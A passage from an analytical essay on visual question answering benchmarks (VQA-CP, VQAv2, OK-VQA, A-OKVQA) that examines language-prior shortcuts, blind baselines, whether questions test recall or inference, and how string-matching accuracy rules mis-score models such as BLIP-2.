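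The same paper proposed a model called GVQA, which separates recognising what is in the image from working out what kind of answer the question needs. On VQA-CP, it scored about six points higher than SAN, the model it builds on, but on VQAv2 it scored about four points lower. Many other methods followed, and by 2020 the best published scores on VQA-CP were above 50%.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, argued that much of this progress was an illusion. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. VQA-CP is built so that the test answers are roughly the reverse of the training answers. This is a serious weakness with yes/no questions, because if the answer to nearly all questions of one type is "yes" in training, "no" is the obvious guess in the test.

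To prove the point, they wrote a program that ignores the image and all but the first few words of the question. It picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare in training for that type of question. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on questions about numbers, higher than any of the published methods they compared. It scored almost zero on all other questions, but its overall score of 31.81% was slightly higher than GVQA's.

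Researchers may not have meant to exploit this. VQA-CP has no validation set, so many of them tuned their methods on the test set, where any method that happens to reverse the training answers scores well. To check that a method did no harm on normal data, they then trained a second copy on VQAv2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common and there is little to reverse.

Teney and colleagues instead held back 8,000 training questions from VQA-CP and tested the same trained model on both these questions and the test set. One of their deliberately crude methods prevents a standard model from giving its highest-scoring answer. This raised accuracy on yes/no questions in the test set from 42.98% to 82.44%, but accuracy on the held-back questions fell from 79.45% to 44.12%.

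They still consider VQA-CP useful, provided that researchers test the same trained model on both kinds of data and focus on questions whose answers aren't yes, no or a number. They criticize methods designed for VQA-CP. MCB is older than the benchmark, so its designers couldn't have tuned it that way, and its drop in score is still evidence that a model can score nearly 60% on VQAv2 while relying heavily on the usual answers to each type of question.

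### No image and no VQAv2 training

MCB, LXMERT and the text-only model that scored 43.01% were all trained on VQAv2's own questions. Zero-shot models such as BLIP-2 were not, which removes one source of inflated scores. BLIP-2 could not have learned from the training questions that "2" is the most common numerical answer in VQAv2. The difference between VQA-CP's training and test sets doesn't affect BLIP-2 either, because it doesn't use the training set.

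A zero-shot model has other priors, which come from the text its language model was trained on. It can learn from that text, without VQAv2, that bananas are yellow. *VLind-Bench* (2024) uses "language prior" in this wider sense, for answers that come from learned facts or common sense and ignore the image. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) adds that benchmarks made from internet photographs favour such priors, because the photographs resemble the models' training data. The pairing in VQAv2 also works against these priors, since "yellow" can't be right for both photographs in a pair, but it doesn't help where workers found no second photograph.

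A fair baseline for BLIP-2 would therefore be a language model that gets no image and has never trained on VQAv2, rather than the trained text-only model that scored 43.01%.

An early example is Frozen, a system that Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) describe in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. It works on a similar principle to BLIP-2. An image encoder learns from about three million captioned pictures to produce input for a language model of seven billion parameters, which stays unchanged. For comparison, they trained a "blind" version in the same way, but with every picture blacked out. Zero-shot, Frozen scored 29.5% on VQAv2 and the blind version scored 26.2%, almost 90% of Frozen's score.

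In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used an even simpler connection, a single layer between the image encoder CLIP and the language model GPT-J. Their blind baseline is GPT-J with no image input. The table shows both pairs of results, including those with one or four worked examples from VQAv2 in the prompt.

| Model | No examples | One example | Four examples |
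|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| Frozen, blind | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-J with CLIP | 33.33 | 39.93 | 40.34 |
| GPT-J, no image | 20.60 | 35.11 | 36.99 |

With no examples in the prompt, images raised GPT-J's score by 12.7 points, far more than they raised Frozen's, but some of this gain did not come from seeing the image. When Merullo and colleagues replaced CLIP with an untrained image encoder with random weights, GPT-J scored 25.34%, about eight points less than with CLIP. The trained layer had presumably learned to prepare the language model to talk about pictures, whatever the picture was. Frozen's blind version has the same advantage, because its encoder also trained on captions, so the eight-point gain is the fairer one to compare with Frozen's.

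A single example raised the score of GPT-J without images by 14.5 points, and with four examples this text-only model scored higher than GPT-J with CLIP did with no examples. One example can't teach a model much about the world. It probably gets GPT-J to answer in a word or two and then stop, which matters a great deal because Merullo and colleagues mark only the first word of the output. A low zero-shot text-only score can therefore mean that the model replied in the wrong format, in which case subtracting it from the score with images will exaggerate what the image contributed.

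This bears on the comparison between BLIP-2 and Flamingo-80B, whose "zero-shot" prompt contained two examples without images. Two later studies of open models of Flamingo's type suggest that the text in such examples matters more than the images. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) found that removing or shuffling the images in the examples lowered scores on VQA tasks by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Replacing the questions in the examples with random ones lowered scores by 9.5 points, and the model often defaulted to answering "no". *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result and also tested removing the photograph that the final question was about. Models still kept at least half of their VQA score without it.

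BLIP-2 is a much stronger model than Frozen or GPT-J with CLIP, so a blind baseline for it on all of VQAv2 would be better evidence than any of these results. The closest available result is from Khan and colleagues, who found that its language model scored 71.9% on yes/no questions and 34.3% on questions with other non-numerical answers in the reasoning split. If it did equally well on such questions throughout VQAv2, and its score on numerical questions matched that of the text-only model Goyal and colleagues trained on VQAv2, it would score a little under 50% overall. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because it exceeds the 44.26% that the trained model scored on the test set, and because the reasoning split leaves out the questions on which people disagree.

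Even with this generous estimate, the image accounts for at least 15 points of BLIP-2's 65.0%. The true figure is probably well above 20, and much larger than for Frozen. BLIP-2 clearly uses the images, but a language model could get about 40 of those 65 points without them, so the part of the score that could count as evidence of visual reasoning is much smaller than the total.

Withholding the image from a vision-language model measures this part imperfectly, because the missing image may itself disrupt the model's performance. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B answers text-only questions better when a small added network supplies made-up image features than when it gets none. Some of the gain may come from the added network's training on such questions, but LLaVA also improved on tasks the network hadn't trained on.

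Newer models can also score very low without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on questions from 21 benchmarks. The models scored 5% to 9% without the image and 40% to 69% with it. Many of those questions are about charts and documents, and their answers are much harder to guess than the answer to "What color is the banana?"

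## Whether OK-VQA tests reasoning or recall

OK-VQA should be a better test of reasoning than VQAv2, because its questions are supposed to need something that the photograph doesn't show. Workers had estimated how old someone must be to answer the original VQA questions, and Marino and colleagues calculated from those estimates that a child of ten or younger could answer more than 78% of the questions. They wanted questions that required more knowledge. Selvaraju and colleagues define reasoning to include both recall and inference, so nearly every such question counts as a reasoning question under their definition.

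Recall means retrieving a fact the model has stored, while inference means reaching a conclusion that is neither shown in the picture nor stored as a fact. A model can be good at recall and poor at inference.

### How the questions were written

Workers writing questions for OK-VQA were told not to ask what is in the picture or how many of something there are. Many did so anyway, and others wrote nonsense or questions that didn't depend on the picture, so a manual filter removed about 60% of the questions. Workers also often asked "What season is it?" about snowy photographs, which made "winter" far too common an answer. To reduce this kind of repetition, Marino and colleagues then removed questions whose most common answer already occurred more than five times. They also removed questions on which no annotators agreed. That left 9,009 questions for training and 5,046 for testing, each with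 answers from five people.

Workers also sorted the questions into ten categories of knowledge: transport; commercial brands; household objects and clothes; sport; cooking and food; geography, history, language and culture; daily life; plants and animals; science and technology; and weather. Questions for which no category clearly got the most votes went into "Other". The categories describe topics, so they don't show how much reasoning a question takes. The most common answers include "banana" and "carrot" for cooking and food, "cat" and "elephant" for plants and animals, and "laptop" and "phone" for science and technology. These are all visible objects, so some of the questions may just be indirect ways to ask what is in the picture.

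### Recognising, recalling and inferring

OK-VQA pairs a photograph of an elephant near people in a jeep with the question "What is this animal poached for?" *Select, Substitute, Search* (Jain, Kothyari and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show how such questions work. A model has to recognise that "this animal" is the elephant, then recall that poachers kill elephants for their tusks. The answer is "tusk", so the model has nothing left to infer. If someone replaces "this animal" with "elephant", a web search can answer the question without the photograph.

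The questions about Roosevelt and the church also require only recognising something in the image and recalling a fact about it. The same is true of several questions that Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021) present as successes for their system in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*. The system recognises a train and gives 1804 as the year trains were invented, or recognises bananas and answers that people get them at a grocery store.

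An example from A-OKVQA, a later dataset, does have a third step. The picture shows an old man with a cart. The model has to recognise the cart, recall that people use that type to avoid walking, and conclude that the man probably has trouble walking. That conclusion is neither visible in the picture nor a general fact about carts.

There seems to be no published count of how many OK-VQA questions require only recall. Jain and colleagues found that 18% fit the elephant pattern, 7% only require reading text in the image, and 12% ask for opinion or speculation. The remaining 63% or so showed no clear pattern. Their example is "If wearing proper glasses what might this picture do?"

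Schwenk and colleagues, who built A-OKVQA, wrote that OK-VQA's questions lean towards "simple lookup knowledge" and that most do not require much reasoning. They had a reason to find fault, since they were introducing a replacement. But two of them, Marino and Mottaghi, had also built OK-VQA, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss.

### Faults in the questions and answers

Some questions passed the filter even though they don't need both the image and outside knowledge. Jain and colleagues give "Pigeons are also known as what?", which doesn't need the image, and "Which breed of dog is it?", which they say needs only the image. Their sorting is debatable in places. They class "Which of these streets is famous for theater?" as needing only reading, but someone who can read the street signs still has to know where the theaters are. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* gives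 "Why are people wearing helmets?" as an example of a question that needs outside knowledge, but the question mentions the helmets, so a model could answer "safety" without the picture.

Jain and colleagues also found that 48.9% of the answers in the test set occur in the training set. Many systems of the time exploited this overlap by choosing from a list of common training answers. Marino and colleagues report that the 2,000 most common answers cover 88.5% of the test set. This figure is much higher, probably because the two groups counted answers differently. Either way, the overlap is a much bigger problem for scores from models trained on OK-VQA than for BLIP-2's zero-shot score.

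The reference answers can be unreliable too, because the annotators often didn't know the fact either. Asked when a two-wheeled vehicle (a motorcycle) was invented, two of the five annotators wrote 1885, and the others wrote 1845, 1915 and "30's". *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) lists wrong answers, subjective or unanswerable questions and unclear wording among the problems of existing datasets, including OK-VQA and A-OKVQA. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023) treats an A-OKVQA question as answerable if at least three of its ten reference answers are equivalent, and 14% fail even this lenient test.

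*Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations* (2023) sorts 50 wrong answers from each of the two benchmarks into five types. Three are the model's errors: missing knowledge, misperceiving the image and misunderstanding the question (for example, answering "suitcase" when asked what people pack in it). The other two are faults in the marking and in the dataset. It is striking that none of the types is a wrong conclusion from correct facts, although some of the misunderstandings may have been failed inferences.

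### Answering from a caption

If OK-VQA mostly tests knowledge, a language model with broad knowledge should do well given only a rough description of the picture. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that can't take images as input. A captioning program described each photograph in a sentence, such as "A blue and white train traveling down train tracks". They gave GPT-3 this caption, the question and 16 worked examples from OK-VQA. In a stronger version, Yang and colleagues chose examples similar to the question, asked GPT-3 five times with different examples and kept the answer it gave the highest probability.

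| What GPT-3 received about the image | Random examples | Chosen examples, five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.2 | 30.1 |
| One computer-written caption | 42.0 | 46.9 |
| Five human captions | 48.0 | 53.3 |

With a single general caption per image, GPT-3 beat the best model trained on OK-VQA at the time, which scored 39.4%. On VQAv2 the same method scored 55.9%, about 18 points below a leading trained model. The caption for one VQAv2 photograph describes a man flying through the air on a snowboard but doesn't mention his jacket. When asked what colour the jacket was, GPT-3 answered "black", but it was red. Many VQAv2 questions are about such details, while knowing what the picture is of is often enough for OK-VQA.

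GPT-3 scored 46.9% on OK-VQA, and it got almost two thirds of that from the question alone. Marino and colleagues had concluded that their filtering worked and that the benchmark needs the image, because a small network they trained on the questions without images scored only 14.93%. That score was low largely because the network was weak. In *Incorporating Vision Encoders into Retrieval Augmented Visual Question Answering*, Xueyan Li (2023) trained two newer language models on the questions alone, and they scored 28.0% and 30.8%.

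These text-only results used OK-VQA's own questions as examples or training data. Guo, Li and colleagues did not use them in *From Images to Textual Prompts*. Their system, Img2LLM, captions the parts of the image relevant to the question, turns the captions into simple questions with answers, and puts these in the prompt as examples. With the language model OPT-175B, it scored 45.6% zero-shot, close to BLIP-2's 45.9%.

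OPT-175B is much larger than BLIP-2's language model, but Li and colleagues also tested BLIP-2 with OPT-6.7B, which allows a fairer comparison. OPT-6.7B scored 36.4% when BLIP-2 connected it to an image encoder and 38.2% when Img2LLM gave it only text. Direct access to image features gave no advantage here, though Img2LLM's example questions also showed the model what kind of answer to give. Such examples help a lot even when they are about unrelated images. Adding them raised a 30-billion-parameter OPT's score from 23.5% with captions alone to 35.9%.

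The examples apparently contained a correct answer for about 57% of the OK-VQA questions, according to Guo and colleagues. The examples came from descriptions of the image, with no search for outside facts. For these questions, then, a description of the image can supply an answer that earns credit, though the model still has to pick it out, which may take knowledge.

A caption replaces only the recognition step, and GPT-3 could have recalled a fact or made an inference after reading it. The caption results therefore show that OK-VQA requires little visual ability from a model, but not whether GPT-3 answered by recall or by inference.

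### Why larger language models score higher

Li and colleagues attribute Flamingo-80B's lead over BLIP-2 on OK-VQA to the greater knowledge in its larger language model. Comparisons that change one part of a system at a time partly support this explanation. The table gives the resulting gains in percentage points.

| Change | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B to OPT-6.7B | 0.3 | 4.7 |
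| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL to FlanT5-XXL | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Img2LLM, OPT-6.7B to OPT-175B | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL, better image encoder | 0.7 | 1.3 |

In every case, a larger language model raises the score more on OK-VQA than on VQAv2. But size doesn't fully explain Flamingo's lead on OK-VQA. The nine-billion-parameter Flamingo and BLIP-2 with OPT-6.7B are similar in size and score about the same on VQAv2 (51.8% and 52.6%), yet Flamingo is 8.3 points ahead on OK-VQA. Flamingo's language model may have learned more for its size, or the two text examples in its prompt may have helped more on OK-VQA.

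Larger language models are also better at inference, so the gains from size don't prove that smaller models lacked facts. Giving a model the facts is a more direct test. Xueyan Li trained InstructBLIP, BLIP-2's successor, on OK-VQA, and it scored 58.9%. With documents from a Google search, the best version scored 62.9%. The first score shows only that most questions don't need a search. Li takes it as a sign that they don't need external knowledge, but the model had already learned when church services are usually held and what a frown means, which is also knowledge from outside the picture.

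The documents may have helped only a little because the model already knew most of the facts, or because it was bad at using what the search found. Li noticed that the model often ignored the documents and gave the same answer whichever one it received, so the second explanation accounts for at least part of the small gain.

Newer results haven't changed this much. In *PromptCap* (2022), GPT-3 reached 60.4% on OK-VQA with captions written to suit each question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of the three models in the October 2026 comparison mentioned earlier, takes images directly and scored 54.5%. A text-only language model from 2020 is therefore still competitive on this benchmark, although GPT-3 is far larger than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and was given worked examples, and its captioning program may have done part of the answering.

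Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also built a system of this kind, *OAD-Promoter*. They add descriptions of individual objects to the captions because they find that language models fall back on common answers, such as yellow for bananas. Their system treats an answer as biased if an ordinary VQA model and a model given only the question both produce it. This test is crude because it can also flag correct answers, since most bananas are yellow.

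### How A-OKVQA tried to require more

Schwenk and colleagues introduced A-OKVQA ("augmented" OK-VQA) in 2022 to require more common sense and reasoning. It has 24,903 questions about COCO photographs that were chosen because they show more than three objects. Each question had to require looking at the image, some common sense or specialised knowledge, and "some thinking beyond merely recognizing an object". It also couldn't be too similar to earlier questions, so workers saw the five most similar ones while writing.

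The researchers then removed every question that Pythia, a 2018 VQA model, could answer from the multiple-choice options. Three other workers checked the rest, and the researchers kept a question only if most of those workers thought it met the rules. The whole process excluded 60% of the questions. For each question that remained, three workers wrote a rationale, a sentence or two explaining why the answer is right.

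These rules are stricter than OK-VQA's, but recalling a fact is also "thinking beyond merely recognizing an object", so a question about elephant poaching could pass. Removing the questions Pythia could answer makes the dataset harder, but not necessarily a better test of inference. In a sample of 1,000 questions, annotators found that most needed common sense or visual knowledge, such as that muted colours suggest the 1950s, and fewer needed encyclopedic facts. The questions therefore require a different mix of knowledge from OK-VQA's, but a model may still only have to recall it.

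Guessing from the question works less well than on OK-VQA. A smaller version of GPT-3 scored 11.5% without the image when it had to write its own answer. In the multiple-choice version, however, a model can often find the answer without the question. CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches a picture, chose the right one of four options 53.9% of the time when it received only the image and the options. Adding the question lowered its accuracy to 45.7%. So for about half of the questions, a model can find the right option by recognition alone, because it is the one that best fits the picture.

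Accuracy also depends on how common the answer is. GPV-2, the best model that Schwenk and colleagues tested, scored 44.7% on questions whose answer occurred more than 200 times in the training data and 10.2% on those whose answer occurred five times or fewer. Of the knowledge types, it did worst on encyclopedia facts (25.2%) and better on common sense (39.8%). Encyclopedia questions usually need only a lookup, so they should have been among the easier ones if the difficulty were mainly in the inference.

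### Counting the steps

*II-MMR* (Kil, Tavazoee and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many reasoning steps A-OKVQA questions take. Given each question and its correct answer, BLIP-2 wrote out the reasoning that leads to the answer, and each sentence counted as one step. By this count, 69% of the questions need one step and 31% need two or more.

The count is rough. Three people checked 100 examples each and agreed with the number of steps 71% of the time. One sentence can contain both an observation and a fact, which makes the count too low. But Kil and colleagues count the Roosevelt question as two steps, one for recognising the teddy bear and one for knowing the president. A question can therefore count as multi-step reasoning without requiring any inference, so the share of questions that require inference could be well below 31%.

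On A-OKVQA, BLIP-2 scored 46.70% on the one-step questions and 46.54% on the others. Its overall score, 46.05%, is oddly lower than both, so small differences mean little here. If BLIP-2 needed the extra steps, the multi-step questions should be harder. On GQA, where the number of steps comes from the data used to generate the questions, it scored 42.4% on one-step questions and 7.7% on two-step ones. Miscounting the steps would shrink such a gap on A-OKVQA but probably wouldn't erase it. It seems more likely that BLIP-2 answers many of the "multi-step" questions directly.

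Asking BLIP-2 to reason step by step before answering lowered its A-OKVQA score from 46.1% to 36.1%. Kil and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong or irrelevant explanations. BLIP-2's score without this prompting, at least, doesn't seem to depend on reasoning it can write out.

### Is choosing the right fact a form of reasoning?

Defenders of OK-VQA can reply that a model must first work out which knowledge a question needs, which Marino and colleagues counted as part of the task. The elephant photograph also contains people, trees and a jeep, and a model may know hundreds of facts about elephants when only one answers the question. Choosing that fact takes some understanding of both the scene and the question.

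The system that Jain and colleagues built makes this choice explicitly and often gets it wrong. On OK-VQA questions of the elephant type, it picked the right words to replace 67.2% of the time and the right object 55.1% of the time, and it gave the right final answer 30.5% of the time. This is decent evidence that selection is hard for a program that does it in separate steps. A language model may not need those steps, because its training text contains many sentences in which "elephant", "poached" and "tusks" occur together, and the first two words may be enough for it to produce the third.

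A test can distinguish selection from association only if it includes cases where the two lead to different answers. One OK-VQA question shows a train and asks "Where does this vehicle stop?", with the answer "train station". If the picture showed a toy train on a carpet, a model that chooses facts to suit the scene would change its answer, while one that associates trains with stations might not. OK-VQA can't test for this difference because its 14,055 questions use 14,031 different photographs, so hardly any questions share a picture, let alone form pairs like those in VQAv2.

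Another approach is to test the steps separately by asking the model to name the object and, in a text-only question, to state the fact. If the model fails either step but answers the full question correctly, it probably reached the answer some other way. Tang and colleagues, whom Jain and colleagues cite, found that text-only models failed 50% to 60% of the sub-questions for multi-step questions they had answered correctly.

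Explanations that a model writes after answering are much weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question, the answer it had produced, and the words "This is because", and it gave sensible reasons, such as that the first locomotive dates from 1804. But GPT-3 had already answered, so the reason may have played no part in producing the answer.

The human-written rationales in A-OKVQA allow a better experiment. When Schwenk and colleagues gave GPV-2 a rationale with each question, its score rose from 40.7% to 51.7%. When they blanked out the answer in the rationales, the score was only 43.9%. A model that lacked facts but was good at inference should have kept most of the gain. Perhaps GPV-2 couldn't infer the answer from the rest of the rationale. Or perhaps many of the rationales were useless without the answer, as "people poach elephants for their ____" would be, in which case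 those questions tested recall.

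## How answers are marked right or wrong

VQAv2 and OK-VQA scores come from comparing the text of a model's answer with the text of answers that annotators wrote. Nobody checks the answer against the photograph. This worked fairly well while most models chose from a list of common training answers, because they had learned the annotators' wording in training. BLIP-2 writes its own answers and never trained on the annotators' answers, so the comparison produces more marking errors.

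### The VQA accuracy rule

The simplest way to mark an answer is exact match, which counts it as right only if its text equals a reference answer. VQAv2 has ten reference answers per question, from ten different people, and its marking rule, VQA accuracy, adds partial credit according to how many of them wrote the same thing. For any group of annotators,

credit = min(1, number of matching annotators ÷ 3).

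The official score averages this credit over the ten possible groups of nine annotators, each leaving out one person. VQA's *Results Format Overview* explains that this keeps the scores consistent with human scores. An annotator's answer can be compared with only the nine others, so a model's answer is also compared with nine at a time.

If *k* of the ten annotators match the model's answer, then *k* of the groups leave out one of them and have *k* − 1 matches. The other 10 − *k* groups have all *k* matches. The table shows the result for up to four matches.

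| Matching annotators | Groups that leave out a match | Other groups | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 group at 0 | 9 groups at 1/3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 groups at 1/3 | 8 groups at 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 groups at 2/3 | 7 groups at 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4 groups at 1 | 6 groups at 1 | 1.0 |

Four matches out of ten are therefore enough for full credit. If no answer to a question has four matches, even the best possible answer gets only partial credit, so the highest possible score is below 100%.

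The documentation of AllenNLP, a research toolkit, gives the formula without the official procedure's averaging, so three matches earn 1.0 instead of 0.9. Small differences between published scores may come from scoring variations like this.

The official program standardizes the model's answer and the reference answers before comparing them. It converts letters to lowercase, removes articles and most punctuation, restores missing apostrophes and turns number words into digits. It doesn't change plurals, prepositions or synonyms.

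### A worked example

Suppose a VQAv2 question asks "What is the cat lying on?" The ten annotators write "couch" three times, "the couch" once, "sofa" twice, "Sofa." once, "furniture" twice and "cushion" once. Tidying these answers gives four votes for "couch", three for "sofa", two for "furniture" and one for "cushion".

| Model's answer | Matches | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| couch | 4 | 1.0 |
| sofa | 3 | 0.9 |
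| furniture | 2 | 0.6 |
| cushion | 1 | 0.3 |
| settee | 0 | 0 |
| on the couch | 0 | 0 |
| The cat is lying on the couch. | 0 | 0 |

"Settee" is as good an answer as "sofa" and more precise than "furniture", but it scores zero. The full sentence also scores zero, although it contains the most popular answer. A language model that never received the photograph might well guess "couch", which would get full credit.

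### Five annotators on OK-VQA

OK-VQA has only five annotators per question, so Marino and colleagues count each annotator's answer twice and then apply the VQAv2 rule. One match counts as two and earns 0.6, the only partial credit possible, and two matches count as four and earn 1.0. Full credit requires the same share of annotators as on VQAv2, but matching one person's odd answer earns 0.6 instead of 0.3.

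For the motorcycle question described earlier, two annotators gave 1885 as the year of invention and one gave 1845. A model gets full credit for answering 1885 and still gets 0.6 for answering 1845. The Allen Institute for AI notes on the benchmark's website that workers often disagreed because the questions were difficult, and that researchers can also restrict a test to questions with high-confidence answers.

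Marino and colleagues also reduce each answer to its stem, so that "skis" and "skiing" both become "ski". This prevents some answers from unfairly scoring zero because of a different word ending, which can still happen on VQAv2. The Allen Institute for AI later released version 1.1 of the answers, with a better stemming method but the same questions and images. The same model answers could therefore score slightly differently on the two versions.

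### Correct answers that score zero

In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) measured how often the rule's results differ from human judgments. They collected about 22,100 answers from BLIP-2 and three other systems on the VQAv2, OK-VQA and VG-QA datasets. For each answer, five crowd workers saw the image and question, but not the reference answers, and judged whether the answer was correct.

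In 16.33% of cases, at least four of the five people accepted an answer that had earned less than 0.5. The reverse, where people rejected an answer that had earned more than 0.5, happened in only 1.72% of cases. The rate for VQAv2 alone is probably lower than 16.33%, because that figure also includes VG-QA, which has just one reference answer per question, so a correct answer is more likely not to match it.

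To find out why correct answers lose credit, Mañas and colleagues sorted 400 such cases by hand. The table gives the six most common types. The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases fit several types.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several good answers | 34.25% | Sticks are for "balance" or for "pushing" |
| Too much or too little detail | 27.75% | Flowers are "pink" or "pink and orange and red" |
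| Synonyms | 21.0% | A sign means "no entry" or "do not enter" |
| Poor question or vague answer | 18.0% | There are "many" sheep |
| Workers accepted a wrong answer | 8.25% | |
| Different form of the same word | 5.75% | A building is "rectangular" or a "rectangle" |

Some of these answers hardly deserve more credit. "Many" is a poor reply to "How many sheep are there?", even if four workers accepted it. With the vague answers and the workers' own mistakes excluded, correct answers would still get little or no credit in about 12% of all cases, if the 400 are typical.

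One correct answer that was marked wrong bears directly on claims about anomalies. A VQAv2 question asks what is ironic about a photograph of a boat out of the water. BLIP-2 correctly answered "there is a boat on the street" but scored zero, because the annotators had written "no water", "boat is on dry land" and similar phrases. The question is one of the clearest reasoning questions in VQAv2.

String matching probably often marks correct answers wrong when a question needs explanation, because there are many ways to describe what is odd about a scene and very few ways to say that a bowl is red. It should therefore understate a model's ability most on these questions. Strict and learned matching also give very different scores on WHOOPS!, a benchmark of deliberately strange images.

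Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, found even larger gaps with an older model, ViLBERT. Human marking raised its accuracy by up to 33.5 points, depending on the training and test data. On one VQAv2 question about what was flying in the sky, "kite" scored zero because the annotators had written "kites", although all five human raters accepted "kite".

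On most of the datasets, human marking raised ViLBERT's score more when the model had been trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on, because it hadn't learned the expected wording. BLIP-2 is in a similar position when it is tested zero-shot.

The marking method can also change which model scores higher. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues tested one version of ViLBERT that selects an answer from a list and another that writes its own. The selecting version usually scored higher under string matching, but the writing version scored higher on every dataset when people marked the answers. Mañas and colleagues found no such reversal among their models on OK-VQA, though one gap between models narrowed.

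### Wrong answers that score in full

An answer earns full credit if it matches at least four of the ten annotators' answers, so two opposite answers can both be marked right. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues cite a VQAv2 question about whether a kite is flying high enough. Six annotators answered "no" and four answered "yes", so either answer scores 1.0. ViLBERT answered "yes", but four of the five raters who later looked at the picture rejected that answer.

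Another example, from Mañas and colleagues, is "Is this where boats are supposed to be?" The annotators again split six to four in favour of "no", so a model that picked "yes" or "no" at random would be certain of full credit.

Such even splits are extreme, but some disagreement is common. Mañas and colleagues report that 38.42% of the yes/no questions in their data have both "yes" and "no" among the reference answers. A model that gives the minority answer earns 0.6 even if only two annotators gave it.

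A guessed number can also be marked right. For "How many spots are on this animal?", five annotators wrote "100", while others wrote "20", "200" and "lots". It seems unlikely that all five counted exactly 100 spots, but a model that guesses the same round number gets full credit.

High scores for clearly wrong answers seem to be rare. Among 10,000 VQAv2 questions, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues found 48 where the version of ViLBERT that writes its answers, trained on VQAv2, scored at least 0.9 for an answer that four or more raters rejected. They found 76 for the version that selects its answers.

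Still, when the models had trained on VQAv2, human raters gave both versions a lower overall score on it than string matching did. This may be partly because an answer counted as right only if four of five raters accepted it. Across the study, the raters split three to two on 32% of questions.

### Prompts, length and clean-up

Li and colleagues chose BLIP-2's settings to suit the marking rule. They ended the prompt for the FlanT5 versions with "Short answer:" and used a length penalty of −1 to favour short answers, which they write "align better with human annotation".

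The penalty applies when BLIP-2 chooses among the five candidate answers it keeps while generating text. The usual implementation divides each candidate's log-probability, a negative number, by the answer's length raised to the power of the penalty. A penalty of −1 therefore multiplies the log-probability by the length. If each word counts as one unit, a one-word answer with a log-probability of −1.5 stays at −1.5, while a four-word answer at −1.2 falls to −4.8. BLIP-2 then outputs the one-word answer, although it had assigned the longer one a higher probability.

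Mañas and colleagues argue that adjustments like these result from a flawed metric and shouldn't influence how people build models. The adjustments don't improve what BLIP-2 recognises or infers, but its score would probably be lower without them.

*Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering* (Awal, Zhang and Agrawal, 2023) tested five prompt wordings. The largest version of BLIP-2 scored between 63.27% and 66.06% on VQAv2 and between 47.36% and 50.13% on OK-VQA. The version with OPT-6.7B scored 0% on both benchmarks with the two prompts that lacked a "Question: ... Answer:" format. With the other three, it scored between 51% and 56% on VQAv2.

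They also had a small language model, Zephyr-7B, extract a short answer from each reply before the usual string matching. On A-OKVQA, this raised the average score of LLaVA, which tends to answer at length, from 0.38% to 50.71%, even though its replies were the same. BLIP-2 already gives short replies, and its average rose only from 50.28% to 53.17%.

Awal and colleagues' main results include this clean-up. The table compares them with the scores Li and colleagues published for the same BLIP-2 versions and prompts. Li and colleagues' VQAv2 scores are for the validation set, so they differ slightly from the test scores given earlier.

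| Language model in BLIP-2 | VQAv2, published | VQAv2, with clean-up | OK-VQA, published | OK-VQA, with clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 53.5 | 54.1 | 31.7 | 37.04 |
| OPT-6.7B | 54.3 | 54.55 | 36.4 | 41.75 |
| FlanT5-XL | 63.1 | 63.83 | 40.7 | 45.45 |
| FlanT5-XXL | 65.2 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 49.71 |

VQAv2 scores hardly change, while OK-VQA scores rise by about four to five points. The clean-up is the most likely cause, though the two groups' tests may have differed in other ways.

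With its answers cleaned up, BLIP-2 comes within a point of Flamingo-80B's published 50.6% on OK-VQA, so much of Flamingo's lead, which Li and colleagues attribute to stored knowledge, may come from wording instead. The two text-only examples in Flamingo's prompt could have led it to phrase answers as annotators do. A fair comparison would require cleaning up Flamingo's answers too, which might raise its score.

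Clean-up also helps explain why worked examples raise scores so much. On A-OKVQA, text-only examples raised the score of Kosmos-2, another vision-language model, by 16.34 points under plain string matching but by only 0.47 points after clean-up. LLaVA gained 7.87 points without clean-up and lost 4.84 with it. These models seem to have learned little from the examples except the format.

Answer format doesn't fully explain why BLIP-2 scores lower when asked to reason step by step. Its A-OKVQA score fell in the experiment by Kil and colleagues, which could have been because string matching mis-scored its long replies. But Awal and colleagues cleaned up the replies and still saw a similar drop, from 50.13% to 42.12% on OK-VQA. On A-OKVQA, they recovered the loss by sampling 30 lines of reasoning per question and taking a majority vote, which scored 54.53%, against 54.66% for answering directly.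 Writing out its reasoning thus gave BLIP-2 no advantage, either because it does this badly or because most of the questions don't require it.

### Other ways to compare answers

A looser form of string matching accepts any answer that contains a reference answer. If the reference answer is "couch", this accepts "The cat is lying on the couch", but it also accepts "not a couch", and a model could get credit by listing many pieces of furniture.

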